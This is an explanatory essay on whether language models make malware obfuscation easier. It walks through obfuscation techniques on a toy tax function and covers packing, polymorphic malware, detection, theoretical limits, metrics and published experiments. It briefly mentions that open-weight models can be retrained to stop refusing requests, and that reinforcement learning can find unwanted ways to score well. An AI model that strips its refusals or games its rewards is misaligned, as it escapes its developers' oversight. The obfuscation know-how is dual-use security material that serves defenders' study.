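# Language models that obfuscate code, and the risk to defenders against malware

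## What code obfuscation is and how defenders deal with it

Code obfuscation means rewriting a program to make it harder for people or analysis tools to understand or recognise, without changing what it does. Software companies obfuscate their products to protect trade secrets. Malware is software meant to do harm, and malware writers obfuscate it to keep security products and analysts from seeing what it does. Most malware writers use deterministic obfuscators, conventional tools that apply fixed rewriting rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also obfuscate code by taking in a program as text and writing out another version of it. How much this adds to defenders' existing difficulties depends on what obfuscation hides from them and for how long.

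The usual definition comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, a 1997 technical report on Java programs by Collberg, Thomborson and Low. A change from a program P to a program P′ is an obfuscating transformation if the two have the same observable behaviour. If P finishes without an error, P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P crashes or never stops, P′ may or may not stop. "Observable" means what the user experiences, so P′ may be slower, use more memory or even create extra files, as long as the user does not notice.

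The definition covers every valid input, but in practice developers judge functional correctness (whether the rewritten program still does what the original did) by running a set of tests. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

### One function, rewritten

The function below takes a price in whole cents, adds 20 per cent tax and returns a line of text. For a price of 1000 it returns "Total: 1200".

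```python
def add_tax(price):
    # 20% sales tax
    tax = price * 20 // 100
    return "Total: " + str(price + tax)
```

Collberg and his co-authors sort transformations mainly by whether they target the code's layout, its data, or its control flow (the order in which instructions run). Removing the comment and replacing the names change only the layout.

```python
def f(a):
    b = a * 20 // 100
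    return "Total: " + str(a + b)
```

*Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) describes renaming as one of the simplest and most common obfuscation techniques. Renaming is hard to reverse exactly because the new code doesn't record that `f` was originally `add_tax`. A patient reader can still work out that the function increases a number by a fifth.

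Dead code gives that reader more to get through.

```python
def f(a):
    k = a * 7 - 3
    if a * (a + 1) % 2 == 1:
        return k
    b = a * 20 // 100
    return "Total: " + str(a + b)
```

The product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the condition in the third line is never true and the function never returns `k`. Specialists call such a condition an opaque predicate. The programmer who wrote it knows the result in advance, but an analysis tool has to work it out and may wrongly assume that either branch can run.

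The text "Total: " still reveals the function's purpose. An obfuscator can shift each character one place along, storing the text as "Upubm;!", and have the function shift the characters back when it runs. It can also disguise arithmetic. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025), which tested language models on obfuscated programs, describes a transformation that turns simple expressions into longer equivalent ones. For whole numbers, for instance, `a + b` equals `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)`, where `^` and `&` compare the numbers bit by bit.

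Control-flow flattening, finally, cuts a function into pieces and puts them inside a loop, where a control variable decides which piece runs next. With everything applied at once, the tax function looks like this:

```python
def f(a):
    s = 2
    while True:
        if s == 1:
            t = "".join(chr(ord(c) - 1) for c in "Upubm;!")
            return t + str((a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b))
        if s == 2:
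            b = a * 20 // 100
            s = 3 if a * (a + 1) % 2 == 1 else 1
        if s == 3:
            b = a * 7 - 3
            s = 1
```

The obfuscated code still returns "Total: 1200" for a price of 1000. Someone who runs it on a few prices will probably understand it sooner than someone who reads it. Much of malware defence relies on running suspicious code for the same reason.

### Why honest developers and malware authors obfuscate

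Collberg and his co-authors worried about Java programs because they are distributed in a form that retains almost everything in the source code. Developers were less afraid of outright copying, which copyright law deals with, than of a competitor extracting an algorithm and building it into his own product. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2023), a survey of 571 papers, also lists keeping cryptographic keys secret, enforcing copy protection and preventing cheating in multiplayer games as reasons to protect software. In all these cases the attacker has the program on his own machine and can freely inspect, run and alter it.

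The survey concludes that no practical technique offers complete protection against such an opponent, so a legitimate software company tries to make the attack cost more than it brings in. With malware the roles are reversed, because the criminal is protecting the program and the analyst is taking it apart. The criminal needs to delay analysis and detection only until the malware has made enough money or done enough damage. An obfuscation that any competent analyst can undo in an afternoon may therefore be worthless to a software company but sufficient for a criminal. There is still no agreement on how to measure the strength of an obfuscation, and *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) shows that the criteria in use since 1997 are disputed.

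Legitimate developers and malware writers use largely the same obfuscation techniques, so obfuscation does not prove that a program is malicious. A security product that blocked every obfuscated file would also block a lot of legitimate software.

### Packed, polymorphic and metamorphic malware

Packing is a crude way to hide a program. A packer compresses or encrypts the whole file, which then usually unpacks itself in memory when someone runs it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists many malware programs and hacking groups that pack their files. Many of them use ordinary tools. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, for example, the group Sandworm packed one of its programs with UPX, an open-source packer. Any claim about what language models add for attackers should be compared with what they can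 already do with standard packers.

Polymorphic malware changes its wrapping with every copy. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a white paper from 1996, traces its origins. Early viruses made exact copies of themselves, so scanners could detect them by looking for a characteristic sequence of bytes, called a signature. Virus authors responded by encrypting the body of the virus, but the short routine that decrypted it stayed the same, so scanners looked for that instead. A polymorphic virus therefore generates a new decryption routine for each infection. The first widespread cases, Tequila and Maltese Amoeba, appeared in 1991. A year later, the author of Maltese Amoeba was distributing his mutation engine, the component that generates these routines, for other virus writers to use. By mid-1996, polymorphic viruses made up about five per cent of the more than 8,000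 known viruses, though only 20 of them were in circulation.

But the body under the changing wrapper stays the same, so antivirus companies learned to run a suspicious file inside a simulated computer, wait for it to decrypt itself, and then search the memory for a signature.

Metamorphic malware has no such constant body because it rewrites its own code from one copy to the next. Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that a scanner therefore can't capture, at any point during execution, a fully decrypted virus that looks the same in every copy. Metamorphic viruses existed for DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows, before Windows versions began to appear in the late 1990s. Some sources use the term more loosely. MITRE ATT&CK's page on polymorphic code, *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), lists "metamorphic" as another name for polymorphic code.

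A virus with many variants was not necessarily hard to catch. Win32/Ghost, an early Windows virus, could arrange its ten subroutines in any order, giving 10! (3,628,800) versions, but a scanner could still find it with ordinary search strings. Ször and Ferrie also remark that a virus writer had to spend weeks or months on a new polymorphic virus, and bugs often kept it from spreading, while a researcher might work out how to detect it within minutes or days. All three kinds of malware are decades older than language models. If the models change anything here, it will probably be how much labour it takes to produce new variants and what share of them still work.

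### What a defender does, and what obfuscation disturbs

Defenders generally try fast, automatic methods before slow, manual ones. The fastest is to compare a file with a database of signatures. According to *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012), a human analyst traditionally writes each signature, which must be general enough to match variants of a threat without matching legitimate files. Obfuscation disrupts this stage most. It can make an old threat look new, and signatures cannot catch a threat that nobody has seen before. A signature still works on obfuscated malware only if it describes something the obfuscation left unchanged, such as the constant body of a polymorphic virus in memory.

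Static analysis examines a file without running it. Tools extract the text it contains, the operating-system functions it calls, or sequences of bytes and instructions, or they measure how random its data look. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that the procedure is fast and harmless, but that packing can hide part of the content. Milder obfuscation has narrower effects. Renaming the variables in the tax function leaves its arithmetic unchanged, encoding the text "Total: " defeats a search for that text, and flattening distorts the map of the program's branches that many tools build first.

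Machine-learning classifiers, trained on large collections of harmless and harmful examples, use such features to estimate whether a file is malicious. Unlike signatures, they can recognise malware that nobody has catalogued. However, *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that classifiers built on static features often do markedly worse on real malware that changes its form, because packing and obfuscation alter a file's appearance without changing its malicious behaviour.

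A classifier may also learn to rely on features that have little to do with a program's behaviour. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined the decisions of one static classifier while varying the share of packed files among the samples. Even when every file was packed, the classifier relied mostly on fragments of text and on the digital certificates with which publishers sign their software, and made little use of the program's instructions. Such a classifier may well catch a heavily obfuscated program because the program lacks a certificate, and may misjudge an unobfuscated one for an equally superficial reason. If a rewritten program evades a classifier, the rewriting has not necessarily hidden what the program does.

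Dynamic analysis avoids some of these difficulties. The defender runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated and usually virtual computer, and records which files it changes, which other programs it starts and which servers it contacts. Obfuscation can change how code looks without changing any of this. The flattened tax function returns the same total as the readable one, and an obfuscated program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, likewise states that obfuscation, encryption and packing alter a sample's static features but not its behaviour, and that it is much harder for an attacker to change the behaviour and still achieve the malicious effect.

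Evading behavioural detection is harder, but still possible. Egele and his co-authors describe how some malware detects that it is running in an analysis environment and keeps its harmful functions switched off. This isn't strictly obfuscation, because it changes what the program does, but one sample can combine the two. Behavioural detectors also raise false alarms over legitimate programs. *Trident* calls machine learning on behavioural data "far from solved", partly because many of the models learn accidental correlations instead of real signs of malice.

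Human analysts examine the samples that automatic methods cannot resolve. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies. Most handled between 5 and 20 samples a week, and they worked in a less orderly sequence than textbooks describe. Most began by running the sample or doing a limited static analysis, and analysed it in more depth if that failed. Seven dealt with packed samples by running them and letting them unpack themselves, which one analyst found "much easier" than working through the encryption by hand. All the analysts used virtual machines, and four would rerun a sample on a physical machine if the first run revealed nothing.

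Full reverse engineering, in which the analyst reconstructs the program's logic from its instructions, was often the fallback. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into an overview, a scan of individual components and focused experiments. Reverse engineers typically read the code in the first two phases and run it in the last. Obfuscation slows the reading with misleading names, branches that lead nowhere and text that must be decoded before it can be read. It rarely makes the task impossible, but it takes up the time of analysts, who are in short supply.

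Obfuscation can also take up analysts' time before they examine a sample closely. The analysts whom Yong Wong and her co-authors interviewed commonly gave low priority to variants of known malware, while a sample that matched no known indicator stayed in the queue for closer inspection. A steady supply of rewritten copies could therefore burden defenders even if each copy, once examined, turned out to be known malware. The burden depends on how many copies a sandbox can sort out before a person has to look at them.

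### Prompting, fine-tuning and open weights

A deterministic obfuscator applies fixed rules that preserve a program's behaviour unless the tool has a bug. These rules also tend to leave the same traces each time, so defenders can learn to recognise those of a well-known packer. A language model writes the new version word by word, without fixed rules. It can produce a different version each time, and may introduce a mistake in any of them.

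Prompting is the simplest way to use such a model. The user types an instruction, such as to make the tax function harder to read, and the model writes an answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result depends on what the model learned in its original training and on whether its developer has trained it to refuse such requests.

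Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples of a task with good answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model tends to give similar answers. For example, a company that wants a model to document code in its house style might train it on thousands of the company's own functions, each with the documentation its staff wrote. How well the fine-tuned model does the task depends largely on the quality of the examples.

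In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For ordinary programming, the score can be the share of tests that the code passes. Trainers need a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, but they don't need to provide example answers or know the best solution. The model may find solutions its trainers had not thought of, or ways of scoring well that they did not want.

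Who can use a language model for this work depends on whether its developer releases the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers handles every request, so it can refuse requests, keep records or close an account. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and retrain it, including to stop it refusing requests. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies. Defenders benefit from open weights too, since they can use the model to examine malware samples or a client's confidential code without sending them to an outside company.

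## What theory can settle, and how obfuscation is measured

Computer scientists proved long before language models existed that some of the defender's problems have no perfect solution. But the proofs concern perfect detectors and perfect obfuscators, while real attackers and defenders use imperfect ones. Experiments are needed to find out how well the imperfect ones work, and the usual metrics for obfuscation differ considerably in what they measure.

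### Why no detector catches every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can correctly sort all other programs into viruses and non-viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs with copies of itself. Suppose a perfect detector, D, existed. A virus writer could then build a program that runs D on itself, spreads if D classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if D classifies it as a virus. D would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

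Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, mention a small gap in this argument, which fails if D is itself a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. For any harmless program A, someone could write a second program that runs A and then starts to spread. The second program is a virus only if A finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

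Chess and White, whose work Selçuk and his co-authors summarise, went further and showed that there could be a single virus, able to change its own code, that no program can detect without false alarms, even if analysts have a sample and understand it completely.

These results rule out a detector that never errs, but they don't establish how often a real detector must err. Cohen pointed out that a scanner can be designed to catch any particular virus, but that some other virus can always get past it. He suggested accepting some misses and false alarms.

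Spinellis (2002) showed how much time this concession can save. He proved that even the easier problem of recognising the mutations of one known virus of limited length is NP-complete, which computer scientists usually take to mean that no method is fast in the worst case. In his proof, each generation of an imaginary virus tries the next combination of true and false values in a logical formula and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To decide whether a file could be a descendant, a detector must work out whether any combination makes the formula true, and with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A scanner that flagged every file of the same general form would raise a few false alarms, on versions the virus could never produce, but its running time would grow only in proportion to the length of the file.

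Practical tools involve similar compromises. Selçuk and his co-authors describe a tool that looks for templates of malicious behaviour in programs. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can solve every case. The tool detected all 14 variants of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but missed a third worm, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on the harmless programs it could disassemble.

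### Checking that two programs do the same thing

Anyone who obfuscates a program needs to know whether the new version still does what the old one did. *EquiBench* (2025), a set of 2,400 program pairs for testing language models, defines this check as deciding whether two programs give identical outputs for all possible inputs. This problem is also undecidable in general. Suppose someone adds a line at the top of the tax function that runs another program, A, and ignores its result. The altered function matches the original only if A finishes, so a perfect equivalence checker would again solve the halting problem. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar proof to show that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether two programs differ.

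Limiting the inputs makes the question answerable, but often only with a great deal of computation. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. Mathematical tools can often avoid trying every input, but in some cases they still need a lot of computation. Selçuk and his co-authors cite a proof that deciding whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another is NP-complete in a version of the problem that can be decided.

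This matters more for language models than for deterministic obfuscators. The developer of such a tool has to prove each rewriting rule safe only once, but someone has to check each of a model's rewrites, usually with tests.

### What an obfuscator can and cannot hide

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", so that having its code would be no more useful than being able to run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their definition compares an attacker A, who holds the obfuscated program O(P), with a simulator S, who can only submit inputs to P and see the outputs. Both run for a reasonable time and answer a yes-or-no question about P. For every A there must be an S such that

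|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with access to P = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

In other words, the attacker must be hardly any more likely than the simulator to answer yes.

The proof starts with two programs. Program C contains a long random password and a secret. It returns the secret if given the password and zeros if given anything else. Program D takes another program, runs it on the same password, and returns 1 if the secret comes out. Someone who holds the code of both, however well obfuscated, can feed C to D and get 1. Someone who can only submit inputs would have to guess the password. If the password has 128 random bits, each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns zeros. Having the code therefore lets someone learn something they could not learn from the outputs. Barak and his co-authors then combine C and D into one program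 with a switch, and someone who holds its code can split it back into the two.

The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and it extends to obfuscators that only approximately preserve what a program does. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and stress that obfuscators might still make programs unintelligible in some other precise and useful sense.

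Indistinguishability obfuscation is one such sense. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should feasibly be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. This guarantee is weaker because it does not promise to hide any particular fact. If every version of a program reveals a secret, the obfuscated version may too.

For years, all known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation depended on new mathematical assumptions, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gave a construction based on four long-studied assumptions, but it remains far too slow to use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, estimates in *Obfuscation* (2026) that the running time of such schemes exceeds the tenth power of a security setting that is normally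 100 or 120, which is more than 10²⁰ even at 100. His *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes a faster approach that relies on less tested assumptions and was still infeasible in July 2026.

Even an ideal obfuscator would leave the program's behaviour visible to anyone who runs it, so it would not by itself defeat dynamic analysis.

Neither attackers' tools nor language models offer a guarantee of this sort. In a non-technical essay on the impossibility result, Barak calls this "fuzzy" security, in which someone makes vague claims for a method, people use it, someone else breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it. He also argues that testing reveals little about such a method, because someone really trying to break it will try things the testers did not foresee. With malware, defenders are the ones trying to break the obfuscation, so a rewrite that defeats today's analysis tools may not defeat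 next year's.

The theorems hold regardless of who or what writes the code, so language models do not change them. They do not show whether a model produces working variants more cheaply than an existing tool, or how much longer an analyst needs to examine those variants.

### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Collberg and his co-authors proposed judging an obfuscating transformation by four criteria. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand. They express it as E(P′)/E(P) − 1, where P is the original program, P′ is the obfuscated one, and E is some measure of a program's complexity, so a rewrite that doubles the complexity has a potency of 1. Resilience is how well the transformation withstands an automatic deobfuscator, counting both the effort of building that tool and the time and memory it needs. Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the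 rest of the program. Cost is the extra time and memory the obfuscated program needs to run.

The criteria can conflict. In the tax function, renaming `price` to `a` adds no overhead and is very resilient, but has little potency in so short a program. The opaque predicate may confuse a reader for a while, but a tool that applies some arithmetic can remove it. The encoded text "Upubm;!" may lack stealth, because such an odd string can attract attention.

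Language models also make potency and resilience harder to distinguish. A model that helps an analyst is an automatic tool, but it uses names and comments much as a human reader does, so renaming may hinder it more than it would a conventional deobfuscator.

### The measures used in experiments

Experiments on language models seldom assess all four criteria. Most report one or more of the following numbers.

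The test pass rate is the share of test inputs for which the original and the rewritten program give the same output. If they agree on 18 of 20 tests, the rate is 90 per cent. It is the only measure here that comes from running both programs, but it depends on the choice of tests. Averaging the rate over several programs can also mislead. An average of 90 per cent across ten programs could mean that nine pass every test and one passes none, or that each fails a tenth of its tests, in which case all ten may be broken.

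Shannon entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of different symbols. If pᵢ is the share of the text taken up by symbol i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. In the string "aabb", each letter makes up half the text. Since log₂(1/2) is −1, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. In "aabc", the letter a makes up half and the other two a quarter each. Since log₂(1/4) is −2, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Going from the first string to the second therefore raises the entropy by 0.5 bits, or 50 per cent. Rearranging "aabc" as "caba" leaves it unchanged, because only the frequencies count. In a program, of course, the order of the symbols is essential.

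Which symbols a study counts also matters. *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) counts characters and ignores whether the entropy has gone up or down. *Simplicity by Obfuscation* (De Tomasi, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2025) counts identifiers, the names of variables and functions, and treats a rise in entropy as a sign that the names have become less meaningful. But under its formula, consistent renaming doesn't change the entropy. `add_tax` uses `price` three times and `tax` twice, and the renamed version uses `a` three times and `b` twice, so the entropy is the same.

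Cosine similarity compares two programs as lists of numbers, for example how often each character occurs. The formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of the list treated as an arrow in space. With counts, the score runs from 0, for texts with no symbols in common, to 1, for texts with the same symbols in the same proportions. "aabb" gives (2, 2, 0) and "aabc" gives (2, 1, 1), so their similarity is 6/√48, or about 0.87. Other ways of turning code into numbers give other scores. An exact copy always scores 1, so a high score may simply mean that the model changed nothing. In the experiments by Mohseni and colleagues, the model CodeT5 often just reproduced its input, and scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

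CodeBLEU was designed to compare machine-written code with a reference solution. It combines four measures of similarity: shared sequences of words and symbols, the same measure with extra weight for the programming language's keywords, grammatical structure, and the flow of data between variables. A high score is good when a model is meant to reproduce known code, whereas the aim in obfuscation is usually a low score. However, a low score can also mean that the model has written a program that does something different.

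De Tomasi and his co-authors introduced semantic elasticity, which combines change and correctness in one number:

SE = |ΔCC| × P² / E

P is the pass rate, and E is the number of lines in the new program divided by the number in the old one. ΔCC is the change in cyclomatic complexity, which is essentially a count of the points where a program can branch. Squaring P is meant to penalise errors, but a large change in complexity can outweigh the penalty. A rewrite of unchanged length that adds eight branches and fails half its tests scores 8 × 0.25 = 2, while one that adds a single branch and passes every test scores 1. A flawless renaming scores 0 because it leaves complexity unchanged. The same thing happened in the study, where GPT-4-Turbo averaged 0.730 in the setting where its code passed 28.55 per cent of the tests, and only 0.162 where it passed 80.93 per cent. De Tomasi and colleagues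 call the measure an initial exploration.

### Good scores for a wrong answer

The line that calculates the tax in the renamed function is enough to show how a broken program can score well. Below are the original line and two rewrites.

```python
b = a * 20 // 100           # original
b = (a + 0) * 20 // 100     # first rewrite
b = (a + 0) * 10 // 200     # second rewrite
```

The first rewrite is correct because adding zero changes nothing. The second applies a tax of 5 per cent instead of 20, so for a price of 1000 the function returns "Total: 1050" instead of "Total: 1200".

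Without spaces and comments, the original line has 11 characters and an entropy of 2.85 bits. Both rewrites have 15 characters and an entropy of 3.24 bits, which is 14 per cent higher. The cosine similarity between each rewrite's character counts and the original's is 22/√(19 × 29), or 0.94. The two rewrites contain the same characters in a different order, so no measure based on character counts can distinguish the correct rewrite from the incorrect one.

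Mohseni and his co-authors worked with short pieces of assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions). They look for an entropy change of about 10 to 20 per cent and a cosine similarity above 0.9, and write that similarity this high "confirms the preservation of functional similarity". By those thresholds, the wrong line is a successful obfuscation. They considered it impossible to check whether the code still worked the same way across a dataset as large as theirs, so they had experts inspect part of it instead.

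The error would barely lower the CodeBLEU score either, because swapping the digits doesn't change the code's grammatical structure or data flow. A test at a price of 1000 cents would expose it, but tests at 0, 1 and 3 cents would not, because both versions round the tax on those prices down to zero. The wrong function would therefore pass 75 per cent of the four tests.

### Which number answers which question

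Of these measures, only the pass rate is direct evidence of correctness, and it is only as reliable as the tests. Semantic elasticity includes the pass rate but can conceal it, so a study that reports elasticity should also report the pass rate.

Entropy, complexity and CodeBLEU show that a program's text or structure has changed. The change may make the program harder to read, but the direct test is whether people or AI systems take longer to understand the new version or make more mistakes about it. De Tomasi and his co-authors acknowledge that they measured the code's structure, not its resistance to actual deobfuscation.

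None of these measures shows whether a security product would miss the program, so researchers have to run the detector to find out. Entropy comes closest, because some static tools check how random a file looks, but a change in entropy may make a file more or less conspicuous depending on the tool. Mohseni and his co-authors present their findings as a risk to antivirus products, but their measures (entropy, cosine similarity and expert rankings) do not test one. Even a drop in detection means little unless researchers also check how many of the undetected programs still work.

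## Experiments that prompted or fine-tuned models to obfuscate harmless code

Harmless programs are the easiest way to test how well a language model obfuscates code, because researchers can run the original and rewritten versions side by side and publish both. In 2024 and 2025, several groups experimented with short pieces of assembly, Python, JavaScript and Java. Most prompted existing models, and not all of them ran the resulting code. In the most thorough experiment, researchers fine-tuned seven models on thousands of obfuscated programs. Most of these models then changed code far more than before but still broke much of it.

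### MetamorphASM and the missing test

A metamorphic virus has to carry the engine that rewrites it, which is hard to write and makes the virus larger. Mohseni and colleagues asked whether a language model could do the rewriting instead. They released a benchmark called MetamorphASM in December 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence the following year.

The researchers took program files and libraries from Windows 7 and 8.1, along with some open-source code, converted them to assembly and cut the result into snippets of about twenty instructions. Simple Python scripts then made obfuscated versions of each snippet using three techniques. Dead-code insertion added four or five instructions from a list of about forty that were supposed to have no effect. Register substitution swapped one register, a small storage slot in the processor, for another. Control-flow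 change shuffled blocks of instructions and linked them with jumps. Each technique produced 109,400 pairs of original and obfuscated snippets, or 328,200 in total.

Mohseni and his co-authors selected 15,000 snippets and prompted eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeekCoder-v2, Codestral and Llama 3.1, to obfuscate them. They used prompts with zero to fifteen worked examples and scored the output by entropy and cosine similarity. Three malware specialists also ranked the models on 200 of the samples.

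GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeekCoder-v2 did best. The specialists ranked DeepSeekCoder-v2 ahead on dead code and control flow, with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67 on both, and GPT-4o-mini ahead on register substitution, with 1.00 against 2.00. These rankings are closer than the paper's conclusion that the GPT family is dominant would suggest. CodeGemma and CodeLlama, which were trained mainly on higher-level languages, often wrote irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 stopped producing assembly when the prompt contained fifteen examples.

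The automatic scores add little to the specialists' opinion. The researchers set their target range for the entropy change, 10 to 20 per cent, only after the specialists had picked GPT-4o-mini as the model closest to human work, and they based the similarity threshold of 0.9 on the output of the three best models. These thresholds therefore can't independently confirm that those models did well. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's entropy change fell within the target range in only 5 of its 18 combinations of technique and number of examples. When given at least one example, StarCoder scored 0.97 or 0.98 for similarity, higher than GPT-4o-mini, but the specialists ranked it sixth or seventh out of eight.

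Nobody ran the rewritten code, and probably nobody could have. The authors had removed jumps and calls to other parts of the program to make the snippets less dependent on a particular computer, which left fragments with no defined input or output. For example, whether a register swap is safe depends on whether the code after the fragment still reads the old register. The specialists ranked the models on how they had inserted ineffective code, substituted registers and rearranged instructions, but none of these criteria directly measured whether the program would still work.

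Mohseni and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate a low error rate, since malware that fails on one computer may work on a later attempt. That is plausible, but their study does not measure the error rate.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models beat existing tools. The study's scripts had already applied the same three techniques 328,200 times, using a short list of instructions and some random choices. The best models produced code that at least looked like the scripts' output. Any advantage would have to come from flexibility or from saving someone the work of writing an obfuscator, and the experiment tested neither.

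CodeT5, the small model that mostly copied its input, was the only one the authors trained on the dataset. The entropy of its output differed from the original's by 0.01 to 0.12 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the copying, but one possible reason is that the correct outputs were themselves close to copies of the inputs. A twenty-line snippet still contains all its original lines after five dead instructions are added, so a model that learns to predict the answer piece by piece can get most of it right by repeating its input. The result shows that training on obfuscated code doesn't automatically produce an obfuscator, though it is weak evidence about larger models.

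### Prompted models on Python and JavaScript

De Tomasi and colleagues collected 30 textbook Python functions, such as factorial, bubble sort and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and wrote tests for each, including unusual inputs. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4-Turbo to obfuscate the functions, first with a plain instruction and then with examples in the prompt, and ran the resulting code.

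GPT-4-Turbo gained the most from the examples, with its pass rate rising from about 29 to 81 per cent. Claude's rate rose from 9.00 to 29.97 per cent and Gemini's from 2.01 to 39.23 per cent. With examples, GPT-4-Turbo's rewritten functions usually passed either nearly all of their tests or almost none. Recursive functions, which call themselves, were the hardest. Even with examples, the three models together passed only 42.16 per cent of the tests on them, compared with 55.82 per cent for functions that handle text.

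A pass rate of 2 per cent is very low for functions this simple. Some of the failures may have come from renamed functions rather than broken logic. In the paper's example, the obfuscated version of `factorial` is called `_I1l0O`, and a test that still called `factorial` would fail even if the new code worked. De Tomasi and his co-authors do not break down the failures, so it is unclear how many functions were actually broken.

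Conventional obfuscators usually make code more complex, but all three models made it simpler. With the plain instruction, Claude's versions had on average 1.27 fewer branching points than the originals, GPT-4-Turbo's 1.03 fewer and Gemini's 0.47 fewer. The paper calls this "obfuscation by simplification" and suggests that it could protect code in its own way. However, the more a model simplified a function, the fewer tests the function tended to pass, so in some cases the model may have left something out. A shorter function may also be easier to understand.

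In their master's thesis from Gothenburg, *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, Cîrstoiu and Heng (2025) compared the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B with a conventional tool, the free and deterministic JavaScript Obfuscator. They prompted the model to obfuscate solutions to 30 programming exercises, ten each of easy, medium and hard difficulty. Each prompt included three examples, and they repeated every request ten times. For the easy and medium exercises, they also tried a second set of examples taken from harder problems. Of the 500 resulting programs, 364 (72.8 per cent) passed all their tests. JavaScript Obfuscator produced working code every time at all five of its settings.

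The true share of working programs may be lower than 72.8 per cent, because the medium exercises had only two or three tests each. The model was also unpredictable from one function to another. It obfuscated some correctly in all ten repeats, but failed every time on one of the hard ones.

Many of the failures were errors that a program following fixed rules would not make. The model wrote code that tried to change a value it had declared as a constant, or that referred to a variable that did not exist. In one program, it inserted the meaningless text "AUxxp" into a function call, which made the program crash. Deleting that text would have fixed it. The model may have been imitating the appearance of the coded strings in its examples without including the code that makes them work.

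The model's working programs also differed less from the originals than the tool's did. Cîrstoiu and Heng measured this with CodeBLEU, where a lower score means a bigger change. At its default setting, the tool averaged between 0.183 and 0.245, depending on the difficulty of the exercises. The model averaged 0.298 on easy exercises in its best configuration and 0.48 on hard ones. In one rewrite of a hard function, which scored 0.909, the model changed only the style of an inner function and how the file exports its result.

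Examples from harder problems made the model more reliable. The share of fully correct programs rose from 62 to 74 per cent on easy exercises and from 72 to 88 per cent on medium ones. But average similarity to the original code also rose, from 0.298 to 0.396 on the easy exercises and from 0.407 to 0.444 on the medium ones, so the model may have made fewer mistakes partly because it changed less of the code.

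Some researchers already use a prompted model as a convenient obfuscator despite such errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, had GPT-4o rewrite programs in four languages with 19 techniques, to test whether other models could still find the security flaws in them. The experiment depends on GPT-4o leaving those flaws intact, because a model would be right not to report a flaw that GPT-4o had accidentally removed.

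### Fine-tuning on pairs of Java programs

The most detailed experiment is in *Using Contrastive Learning to Improve Two-Way Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers mainly wanted to test whether language models understand code or only reproduce patterns, rather than to study security. They trained models to obfuscate code and then asked them to deobfuscate it, because a programmer who knows how to replace the name `userIndex` with `i` can usually also read a program and work out that `i` stands for a user's index.

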